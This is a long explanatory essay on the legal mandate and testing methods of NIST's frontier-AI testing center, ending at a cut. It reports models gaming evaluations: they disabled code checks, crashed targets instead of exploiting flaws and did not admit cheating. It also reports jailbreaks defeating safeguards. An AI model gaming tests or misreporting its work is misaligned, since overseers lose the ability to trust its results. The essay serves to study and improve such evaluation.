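# What a Standards-Agency Mandate Allows and Rules Out in Government Testing of Frontier AI Models

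## The agency that tests frontier models for the US government

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the US government's measurement and standards agency. Most of its work has little to do with politics. It keeps official time, calibrates instruments, sells reference materials of known composition and accredits testing laboratories. Since 2023 it has also housed a small center that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The center's staff examine whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, and how well its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. They cannot order a company to submit a model for testing or to withhold one from release.

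Congress founded the agency in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, a name it kept until 1988. The country was industrializing fast and had no common authority on what a volt or a gallon was. American instrument makers often sent their best work to Germany or Britain for calibration. Congress wanted a domestic laboratory whose measurements everyone would accept. Congress left the enforcement of weights and measures to the states.

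The Baltimore fire of February 1904 showed early on what such a laboratory could and could not do. Fire companies came by train from Washington, Philadelphia and other cities, but many had hoses that did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. The Bureau collected and compared more than 600 kinds of hose coupling, and in 1905 the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, adopted a national standard. Cities were free to ignore it, and a century later many large ones still had hydrants that did not match it.

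NIST is a non-regulatory agency, which means it has no general power to make rules for private parties, license their products, fine them or order a recall. The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. NIST can publish a measurement method, but a state inspector, a purchasing office, a court or an insurer decides whether the results have consequences.

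### Five terms at the fuel pump

A driver buying gasoline cannot see whether the pump delivers a full gallon. Explaining the arrangements that make it reasonable to trust the pump requires most of the terms used in standards work.

A *standard* is a published specification of how something should be built, done or measured. The standard for fuel pumps is a NIST handbook, which allows a pump in service an error of about six cubic inches in five gallons, or roughly half a percent. The handbook has no legal force by itself, but pumps have to meet it because states have written it into their laws.

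*Measurement* means giving a quantity a value and stating how uncertain that value is. For example, an inspector tests a fuel pump by pumping five gallons into a steel can and reading the level on the can's neck. The reading can be trusted because a state laboratory has checked the can against its own reference, and has checked that reference against NIST's.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a thing can do, how it behaves or how well its protections hold. Before a new design of pump goes on sale, engineers run it fast and slow and check whether a dishonest owner could adjust it without breaking the seal. This takes many measurements, as well as judgment about which conditions matter. In a *conformity assessment*, someone compares a product or an organization with the standard and decides whether it meets it. A pump that passes gets its sticker, and the inspector takes a pump that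 fails out of service.

A *framework* is looser than any of these. It is an organized list of outcomes and practices that an organization adapts to itself. A station owner's version might include knowing which pumps the station has, guarding them against card skimmers, noticing when one drifts, and having a plan for shutting it down. Two stations could both follow it and do different things. NIST's best-known example is the Cybersecurity Framework, and an inspector could not measure a company against it and say whether the company had passed. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists its six functions as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

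The center evaluates frontier models and drafts guidance for them. It does very little conformity assessment because there are almost no standards for these models to meet. No published standard sets a limit on how skilled a model may be at breaking into computers, so the center's reports compare models with one another and don't give a pass or fail.

### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, and put NIST in charge of it. No act of Congress created it. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), the institute's first mission covered standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and known impacts. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with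 OpenAI and Anthropic, and by the end of the year it had published evaluations of a model from each.

The institute's testers found Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet more capable than the previous version in every area they examined. They also got the model to give answers it should have withheld by using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The report on OpenAI's o1 appeared on December 18, 2024, thirteen days after the full model's release. The institute called both tests pre-deployment evaluations and did work on the models before release, but it published the results afterwards.

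In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Secretary of Commerce, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security." The center's new remit was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons," and it did not mention authenticating content or impacts in general.

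The change was only partly the narrowing that observers usually describe. The remit covered fewer kinds of harm, but it added the assessment of foreign AI systems, including a search for backdoors and covert influence. It also gave the center the diplomatic job of representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. That last task is odd for a measurement laboratory, because the center has to persuade foreign governments that its tests are sound while also arguing against their rules.

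The center got its third name in the fall of 2026, after the White House had begun a campaign to rename AI "SI," short for "Super Intelligence." In this usage the term covers all AI, not just machines that outdo people at everything. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how the campaign reached a Homeland Security briefing about grounded flights. By October NIST was issuing documents from the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The NIST page of that title lists six tasks that match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI." So far the 2026 renaming has changed only the center's name, unlike the 2025 renaming, which changed its work.

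### A month's work

The center's work in July 2026 is fairly representative of its testing. On July 8 it finished a 21-page study of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. The center ran the model on its own cloud servers without needing anyone's permission. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then about seven months old.

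The study also shows why outside measurement is useful. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on a private programming test that the center wrote, and that no developer could have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. Its safeguards blocked most openly malicious hacking requests, but the model refused none of the ten tasks in which testers had it build a working attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose.

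Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, followed two weeks later. The center tested it jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and they published their results a week after the model's release. One test used a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

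For these comparisons, the testers ran the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. This kind of access depends on the companies.

Guidance takes longer. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that in October NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while a developer trains or tests AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. On November 24 the center published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), on measuring "uplift," the extra ability a person gains from working with an AI model. The draft is open for comments until February 22, 2027, and the drafters can start on a final text only after that.

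NIST has long worked this way, and its other offices do too. On May 14, 2026, its cybersecurity staff brought together more than 400 people to discuss how to manage AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on November 2. Z.ai alone released two new models between those dates.

### The same test in other hands

Other organizations also tested Chinese models that summer. UK AISI, a government research body that is neither a standards agency nor a regulator, also found in its own analysis that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, examined the successor model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The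 center had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier and had likewise ranked the model's cyber skills at the top of the open-weight field.

So competent testers can reach much the same number whoever employs them, but the employer affects what companies will share and how the result can be used. Suppose a test finds that an American company's unreleased model can take over that simulated network nearly every time. A regulator could delay the release, and the company, knowing this, would have reason to show the regulator no more than the law required. An intelligence agency could compare the result with its secret knowledge of real attackers, but it would publish little, and it might want to keep any weakness the model found for its own operations. A research institute could investigate the surprising result as far as it liked, but its methods would have no official standing.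 A measurement agency can publish the result and the method in a form that buyers and lawmakers may later adopt, but it has no power to stop the company from releasing the model.

What the United States gains and loses by giving this job to a measurement agency depends on five things. *Measurement* is the ability to say what a test result means and how confident anyone should be in it. *Cooperation* is the willingness of companies to provide models, staff and information they could lawfully withhold. *Depth of testing* is how much of a model the testers can reach, with what tools, for how long and at what stage. *Enforcement leverage* is the ability to make a company change, delay or withdraw something because of a result, directly or through another body. *Independence* is the freedom to choose what to test, report the findings and keep one's job, no matter who dislikes the results.

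A company may well give more access to an agency that cannot punish it. But because that agency depends on the company's goodwill, it may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result.

### How far the older record reaches

The center is three years old, has changed its name twice, and has little record to judge by. NIST has a much longer one. It has published encryption standards since the 1970s and the Cybersecurity Framework since 2014. Brookings also points to its face recognition tests, in which developers voluntarily submit software and NIST ranks it by how accurately it identifies people of different sex, age and racial background. NIST did all of this under the same kind of mandate, in the same department. Its record shows how companies treat a tester that cannot compel them, how more powerful agencies lean on such a tester, and what its staff do when a finding is unwelcome. These are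 facts about the institution, and there is no obvious reason they would stop applying when the product is a frontier model.

The comparison is weaker on the testing itself, because the things NIST tested in the past did not change. NIST asked for candidates for a new encryption standard in 1997, chose one in 2000 and published it in 2001. The algorithm is the same today, so every attack tried on it since then is evidence about the version now in use. A face-matching program is almost as easy to test, because the developer hands over finished software and NIST can run it on the same photographs as often as it likes.

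GLM-5.2 was replaced much sooner. Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026, and the center took 22 days to assess it. NIST published the findings in *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 17, one day after the release of Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 on the cyber tests. Z.ai released its own replacement, GLM-5.3, on August 14, four weeks after NIST published the findings.

A model is also a less definite thing to test than an algorithm. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics when the center left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Its scores also differed on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model must turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in the July 8 study, with an error margin of 0.9, and 24 percent in the joint assessment with UK AISI. A gap that large between two readings would fail a fuel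 pump at inspection, though here a difference in set-up or scoring could explain it.

NIST acknowledges that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured," and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible testing as only beginning to emerge. The agency had a far more settled idea of what counted as success in its work on encryption and face matching.

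The center published its Kimi K3 results in seven days, but to do so it based the model's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, which left a wider margin of error than for any other model in the comparison. Seven days is too short to repeat the encryption procedure, in which outsiders spend years attacking a fixed target before the government relies on it.

So far, the tests have become outdated along with the models they measure, though a good test might last longer. All five models in the GLM-5.2 study scored above 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 95 percent or more on each of three mathematics tests, so the scores did little to show which model was better.

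## What a standards mandate permits, in law and in practice

The center tests frontier models under laws that Congress wrote before such models existed. Congress last rewrote the list of functions in NIST's founding statute as a whole in 1988. The provision on AI became law in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. Neither mentions the center. Its staff work from a list of tasks that the Secretary of Commerce announced in 2025 and could replace at any time. Many of the supposed legal limits on the center come from that list or from habit, not from an act of Congress.

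### What the statutes authorize

NIST's founding statute, codified as *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), gives the agency thirteen functions and thirty-two kinds of activity. Several clearly apply to model testing. NIST may develop "methods for testing materials, mechanisms, structures, equipment, and systems," research test methods for computers, and publish technical data that matter to industry or the public and that nobody else provides. It may also enter into contracts, cooperative research agreements and "other transactions" (deals outside the ordinary rules for government contracts and grants) on whatever terms it thinks appropriate. This power gives the center a legal basis for its agreements with developers.

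The last item on the list permits "other activities similar to those specified." NIST does every other activity on the list by itself or with a willing partner, so it is hard to see how an order to a private company could count as similar.

Under a separate section of the U.S. Code on AI, NIST "shall" advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI, including guidelines for detecting bias in training data and applications. Its director "may" support safety benchmarks, study how well systems withstand attacks, and set up testbeds, which are controlled environments for finding out what makes a system fail. Frontier testing is therefore almost entirely optional under this section. An administration could end it without violating the section, but dropping all of NIST's work on bias would be a violation. The center's own remit leaves out bias, which is lawful as long as another NIST office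 does that work.

The same section authorized $64 million for fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million for 2025, and nothing for later years. An authorization only permits spending. Congress provides the money separately and can keep doing so after an authorization lapses. The center's share is much smaller. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding for 2026 at about $15 million, with $10 million coming from an appropriation and the rest from a two-year loan from a federal technology fund.

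When U.S. federal agencies buy things or write rules, the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* directs them to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, which are mostly private organizations, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that makes an exception must explain it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and rules. *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) defines a consensus body as one whose process is open to interested parties, balanced among them and subject to appeal, and ends in general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

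If a federal department wanted every AI model it bought to pass a test for dangerous capabilities, it would first have to look for a consensus standard. It would find almost none for frontier models. The circular would then allow it to write its own standard, use another suitable one or ask a standards body to produce one. The preference for consensus standards therefore does not stop the center from designing tests or other agencies from adopting them. The preference would matter more once an industry body had published a rival test, because the department would then have to justify not using it.

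Under the circular, methods of measurement that are mainly empirical also ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards based on less objective factors. A document on how to measure a model's hacking skill would qualify for this lighter scrutiny more easily than one that sets a limit on acceptable hacking skill.

### The remit, clause by clause

The first task currently listed on NIST's page for the center is to serve as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial systems. A company with a new model can therefore call one office whose staff know the subject, instead of dealing separately with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. But other departments can still contact the company directly, since "primary" does not mean "only" and the Secretary of Commerce cannot stop them. When the administration put export controls on Anthropic's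 Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the center was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer. The word "commercial" may also exclude models that a developer uses only in-house and never sells.

The mandate also allows "voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluators. Agreements with developers can give testers a model before its release, which no existing statute would. A company may refuse to sign, or sign only on its own conditions, but a voluntary agreement can still contain firm promises. Under its contract power, NIST could ask for a fixed notice period before each release or a minimum number of days with the model, and a company that agreed to these terms would be bound by them. Agreements with evaluators bring in skills that the center lacks. In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risk of models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale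 publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center.

The center is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. Because the work is unclassified, the center can publish its methods, hire people without security clearances and share results with foreign partners such as UK AISI. The restriction is most limiting for weapons. Someone judging whether a model's answer would help to build a chemical weapon may need classified information, and a test built without it can miss a critical step. The mandate still leaves room for classified work, because another task has the center develop and conduct evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, without saying that these must be unclassified.

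The phrase "demonstrable risks" has the most influence on what the center tests. In cybersecurity, at least, a demonstration is easy to recognize because the attack either works or fails. A strict reading would exclude dangers that nobody can yet produce on demand, such as a model that behaves well only while it is being tested. That reading would be circular, because someone often has to spend months building a test for a risk before anyone can demonstrate it.

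In practice, officials have read the phrase loosely. The center's research blog covers models that cheat on evaluations. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also calls for the center to prioritize research on keeping AI systems under human control.

The last task combines diplomatic resistance to foreign regulation with ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. It gives the center a place in negotiations where a shared test could spare companies from repeating the same work in every country. It also makes it awkward for the center to support compulsory testing abroad, even if its own results supported such testing. The goal of "dominance" is also hard to reconcile with the law. Under the circular, a consensus body is one in which no single interest dominates, and the AI section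 of the U.S. Code commits NIST to "transparent and consensus-based processes that are open to all stakeholders." American delegates can try to win every argument within such a process, but they cannot promise the result if it is to be decided by consensus.

### Promoting an industry and testing it

ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as asking in May 2025, "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" and then adding, "And we're not going to regulate it."

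NIST had this combination of purposes before the center was created. Under the statement of purposes in the U.S. Code, it exists both to make American industry more competitive and to provide the measurements on which commerce and public safety depend. Most of its work serves both purposes at once. For example, a manufacturer of pressure gauges sells more of them abroad when foreign buyers trust the American laboratory that calibrated them, and they trust the laboratory because it does not favor American gauges.

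The two jobs conflict when an accurate result would hurt the industry. Congress faced that problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and split the agency in two in 1974. The center's conflict is milder because it grants no licenses, but promotion can still affect which models it tests and whether and when it publishes the results.

Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. Assessments of Chinese models still appeared in July and August, so the order either did not cover them or did not last. Those assessments used American models mainly as the better-performing comparison. The numbers may be entirely right, and UK AISI's part in one assessment supports them. But an outsider cannot tell whether the center would have published an equally thorough study of an American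 model that did badly.

The same agency can handle both promotion and testing if it commits, before seeing the results, to which models it will examine, what method it will use, and when it will publish. Nothing in the statutes would prevent the center from making this commitment, but its remit does not require it to.

### Forbidden, never authorized, or merely customary

People often say that NIST "can't" do something without saying whether a statute forbids it, Congress never granted the power, the agency is short of money, or it just isn't the agency's habit.

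| Limit | What it rests on | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST may not require particular products, solutions or designs in its cybersecurity work for critical infrastructure | Forbidden by statute | Congress |
| NIST's AI risk framework may not require particular products | Forbidden by statute | Congress |
| The center cannot order a developer to hand over a model, open its offices or delay a release | Never authorized by statute | Congress |
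| The center leads only unclassified evaluations and concentrates on a few risks | Custom, set by the Secretary's remit | The Secretary of Commerce |
| The center does not publish a pass mark for dangerous capabilities | Custom, and a lack of agreed science | NIST, with outside experts |
| The center can examine only so many models in depth | Lack of money and staff | Congress, through appropriations |

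The outright bans are few and narrow. The best known is the rule in NIST's founding statute that its director "shall not prescribe or otherwise require" specific solutions. It applies only to the voluntary program for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, though people sometimes cite it as if it covered everything NIST does. A companion rule bars regulators from using information that companies share for that program. No statute in this group forbids NIST from testing an American model or publishing a bad result.

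The powers NIST lacks matter far more. American agencies have only the authority that Congress gives them, and Congress has not given NIST the authority to demand access to a model. An executive order could direct the center to seek access, but without a supporting law it could not oblige a company to grant it.

Limits set by custom are the easiest to mistake for law. For example, the center could publish a voluntary standard that puts a model in a high-risk class if it completes a given attack more than half the time. This would fit the provision that allows NIST to support benchmarks for "safety assurance." But it is difficult to get experts to agree on the threshold, and companies that disliked it might become less willing to cooperate.

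### A center that Congress has not established

Congress has funded the center, and the White House has given it work in the AI Action Plan, but no statute establishes it. A House committee passed a bill in 2024 that would have authorized a similar center, and another House bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would do so now.

In practice, the center's role is not guaranteed. A Secretary can rename it and change its tasks without a vote in Congress, as Lutnick did in 2025. Its head has no fixed term, and other agencies have no duty to consult it before they act on a model. No statute requires the center to publish or to report to Congress, so its staff cannot cite such a duty when someone pressures them. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported in November 2026 that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US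 center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), another version of the same Associated Press story, noted that the center had no permanent leader.

The loose mandate makes it easier for the center to take up new subjects. The AI section that Congress passed in 2021 focuses on trustworthiness, documentation and bias. A center with a task list from that year might have needed an amendment before it could make autonomous hacking its main subject. The legal gap is also limited in one respect, because if a Secretary closed the center, NIST's own AI duties would remain in force and other offices would inherit them.

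Writing the center into statute would make it harder to close or redirect, but would not by itself give it any new power over companies. When Congress wrote NIST's AI work into statute five years ago, it left every part voluntary for companies.

### Can a standards agency compel anyone?

Some people argue that a law letting NIST demand access to a model would turn it into a different kind of agency, because NIST is not a regulator, and forcing private parties to let officials in and hand over evidence is a regulator's power. They often add that companies cooperate with NIST because it cannot force them to, and that a power to compel would destroy the trust its work depends on.

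The premise about NIST is correct, but NIST's own powers show that the premise about regulators is wrong. The U.S. Congress' *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002) lets NIST's director send investigators after a building failure that killed many people or could easily have done so. The team should be in place within 48 hours if possible. After showing credentials and a written notice, its members may enter the property, inspect design and maintenance records, and test or remove pieces of the building. The director can also subpoena testimony and evidence. If someone disobeys a subpoena, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish a refusal as contempt.

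Congress passed the Act because of the collapse of the World Trade Center towers. The engineers who first studied the collapse had no legal powers. They waited months for the building plans, and much of the steel went to scrap yards before they could examine it. NIST opened its own investigation in August 2002, and the Act, which became law that October, extended the new powers to that investigation.

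NIST published its main report on the towers in 2005, with 30 recommendations, and its report on the neighboring 7 World Trade Center in 2008. It could not put any of the recommendations into effect, because the Act expressly gives it no authority to require the adoption of building codes. The Congressional Research Service's *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (2025) explains that these codes are mostly a matter for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The International Code Council, a private body, included a number of the recommendations in its model code, such as an extra stairway for new buildings more than 420 feet high. States and cities then decided whether to adopt those provisions.

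The Act also directs teams to establish the "likely technical cause or causes" of a failure, but it does not direct them to decide who was at fault. Under a neighboring provision of the U.S. Code, no part of a team's report may be used as evidence in a suit for damages arising from the matters it covers, so an owner does not have to fear that a jury in such a suit will see NIST's conclusions. The maintenance records that the owner has to hand over have no such protection, and since 2022 the Code has directed teams to cooperate, where practicable, with people bringing civil suits.

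Money and criminal liability were at stake after part of Champlain Towers South, a condominium building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed, and the people with power to pay victims or change the rules did not wait for NIST to finish investigating. The collapse killed 98 people on June 24, 2021, and NIST announced an investigation under the Act six days later. The lawsuits ended in a settlement of about $1 billion in June 2022, after Florida had passed a law requiring structural inspections of older condominiums. NIST had published no final report by then, and still had not four years after the collapse.

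A standards agency can have the power to compel evidence. NIST has had it for more than twenty years without becoming a regulator, but the law that grants it covers only "the failure of a building or buildings." Congress could pass a similar law for AI, under which investigators could enter a developer's offices after a serious incident, read the logs, question the engineers and publish the technical cause. That Congress passed a separate law for buildings also suggests it did not think NIST's general statute already included such powers.

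The construction cases are less help with the worry about trust, because a building owner will probably deal with a NIST team only once and has no continuing relationship to damage. The center deals with the same few developers month after month and wants their help with the next model. A subpoena after an incident might make the developers' lawyers more careful about what engineers say in ordinary testing. It might also make developers more willing to cooperate voluntarily, to avoid being compelled. The construction cases don't show which effect would be larger.

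They also do not support a power to stop anything. A NIST team that found a dangerous flaw common to hundreds of towers could publish it and urge cities to act, but could not order any building evacuated. The Act covers near misses, but only after a building has failed. On June 23, 2021, the day before Champlain Towers South collapsed, NIST had no right under the Act to enter the building and inspect the concrete. Pre-deployment evaluation of a frontier model is likewise an inspection before any failure, so a law copied from the Act would leave it dependent on the developer's consent.

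## Measurement: what a standards agency can establish about a model

Even when a developer agrees to let the government test a model, the testers still have to turn what the model does into a result that other people can rely on. NIST has worked on problems of this kind for more than a century, but its authority covers only part of what a government wants to know. NIST can measure how capable a model is at breaking into computers and report a number, a method and a margin of error. Deciding how capable is too capable requires judging how much risk people should accept in exchange for a model's benefits, how well hospitals and power companies can defend themselves, and who would bear the harm from a mistake. NIST's staff may know a great deal that is relevant to that decision, but no law gives them the authority to make it.

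### What makes a score worth trusting

*Validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. After the center assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2, NIST reported that the model seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. The tests covered only attacks made through prompts, and NIST noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. So the score is a reasonable measure of how well the model withstands these attacks, but a poor measure of how safe it was to publish the model.

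*Reliability* is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a task once and fail it on the next attempt, which an average score can hide. *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 summary of its guidance on statistical models, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. One set dealt with simple tables of data and the other with whether an argument was logically valid. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table question than at the same logic question. A company could more easily work around table questions that a model reliably gets wrong than logic questions that it gets right only some of the time.

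*Reproducibility* means that other people who follow the same method get the same result, within the stated error. It is easily lost in AI testing because a score depends on the prompt, the software tools the model may use, and how long the testers let it work. This may be why the center's two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 differed. *Uncertainty* is the range within which the true value plausibly lies. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether a three-point gap between two models reflects a real difference.

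In January 2026 the center published NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer runs and scores. It covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends benchmarks for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and describes them as less useful where the task is subjective or a person takes part. Much of what worries people about frontier models falls outside the recommended uses. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses more than 500 runs of 14 models to treat reliability as a separate property from accuracy. In August, NIST announced another draft in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for organizations that need an evaluation tailored to their own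 application.

None of this guidance stops a developer from publishing a bare percentage, with no error margin and no account of the prompt.

### The face recognition tests

The best precedent for testing frontier models is NIST's face recognition program, known in 2019 as the Face Recognition Vendor Test. Developers submit sealed software, which NIST can run but cannot see how it works. NIST tests it all on the same photographs, which the developers never see, and publishes each developer's results by name. A developer therefore cannot tune its software to the photographs or choose the ones that suit it.

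In December 2019 the program's staff published a study of whether accuracy depended on a person's sex, age or race. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four government collections: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and photographs taken at border crossings. In its announcement, NIST described the developers as a majority of the industry.

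A face recognition program compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as the same person. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, which usually means a traveler has to try again at the gate. A false positive is a match between two different people. It can let an impostor through or put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

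False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. At a factor of 100, software that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000 in one group wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 in another. On the immigration photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe, though some algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates on East Asian faces. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. Some developers submitted highly accurate search programs for which the team could not detect any differences in false positives between groups.

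Much of the study's value came from careful choices about what to measure. Real systems nearly always use one threshold for everybody, but Grother and colleagues noted that most academic studies had compared false negatives at a fixed false positive rate, which hid the larger problem. Much of the public debate also relied on two studies of software that classifies a person's sex from a photograph. Poor results on that task do not show that face matching, a different task, is inaccurate.

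The team did not say whether the police or airports should use the technology, and people drew opposite conclusions from its numbers. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association, a trade group, emphasized that the most accurate programs had "undetectable" differences and questioned claims of inherent bias. Bennie Thompson, who then chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, called the results shocking and said the administration should reassess its plans for face recognition. They disagreed about which programs mattered and how much error was tolerable, and neither needed to dispute the measurements.

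However, Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, the system it sold to police departments. The company had said that Rekognition ran only on its cloud service and that nobody could download it for testing elsewhere. NIST therefore had no results for one of the most controversial products on the market. Some entries were also prototypes, and the team advised anyone running a face recognition system to measure its accuracy on their own images.

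Amazon's explanation would apply to most leading American models today. They run on their developers' computers, and a tester usually sends questions in and gets answers back, so a tester who uses secret questions this way reveals them to the developer.

### Passing the test without the skill

A fixed test is vulnerable to anyone who knows what is in it. In the 2010s the US government paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic health records, provided the software had passed certification tests that NIST had helped develop. One requirement was that the software handle a standard set of drug codes, so that a prescription written in one system would mean the same thing in another.

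According to the Justice Department, the software company eClinicalWorks found out which 16 drug codes the certification test used and typed them directly into its program, instead of building in the ability to look up any code in the full database. The software passed, and doctors prescribed with it. After a whistleblower exposed the problem, the company settled the government's case in May 2017 for $155 million, without admitting liability. The test was reproducible, since any laboratory that ran it would have recorded the same pass. But it was no longer valid, because software could pass without being able to handle drug codes outside the test.

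Something similar can happen to an AI model by accident. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which often includes published benchmarks and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model may then do well on a question because that question was in its training data.

AI agents add another problem, because a model with software tools can look for shortcuts during the test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how the center used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. A model can find the solution in a place it should not have looked, such as a published walkthrough of a hacking puzzle on the web. It can also satisfy the automatic scorer without doing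 the task, for instance by disabling the checks its code is supposed to pass.

Models solved tasks by cheating in only a few tenths of a percent of the records on two well-known public benchmarks. The share was 4.8 percent on the center's internal test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. There, models crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of breaking in through the flaw. These figures are minimums because they include only the cheating that the center found. According to CyberScoop, UK AISI found that every model it tested for this behavior had tried to cheat and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

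Hamin and Edelman suggest that testers read the records of what models did, close loopholes in the tasks, state the rules in the prompt, and agree on which tools a model may use in a given benchmark. A standards agency is well placed to help with the last of these. If one laboratory allows web searches and another does not, their scores for the same model are not comparable, and neither laboratory can fix this alone.

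Keeping the questions secret is the usual protection against contamination. In July 2026 NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from the center, started AI Technology Evaluation, a program that applies the design of the face tests to AI models more widely. Under the program's road map (NIST 2026), outside organizations contribute unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes each named model's scores with their uncertainty. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas, but it launched with three tests and results from a single model. In the first three tasks, models analyze images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

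None of the three assesses a dangerous capability. NIST's *FAQs* for the program also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and repeat that the agency does not approve or endorse any product. So far the program mainly shows that NIST can run a sealed test of AI models.

When an agency keeps its test questions secret, outsiders cannot reproduce the result or check that the questions were fair. This is true of the center's private programming test and even more so of a classified one, such as the test of cyber capabilities that Executive Order 14409 set up in June 2026. Outsiders then have to trust the tester, which is a good reason to give the job to an agency with a reputation for accurate measurement and no product to sell. Secrecy also makes that reputation easier to damage, because readers who suspect political pressure cannot check by running the test themselves.

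### Sixty percent on 200 tasks

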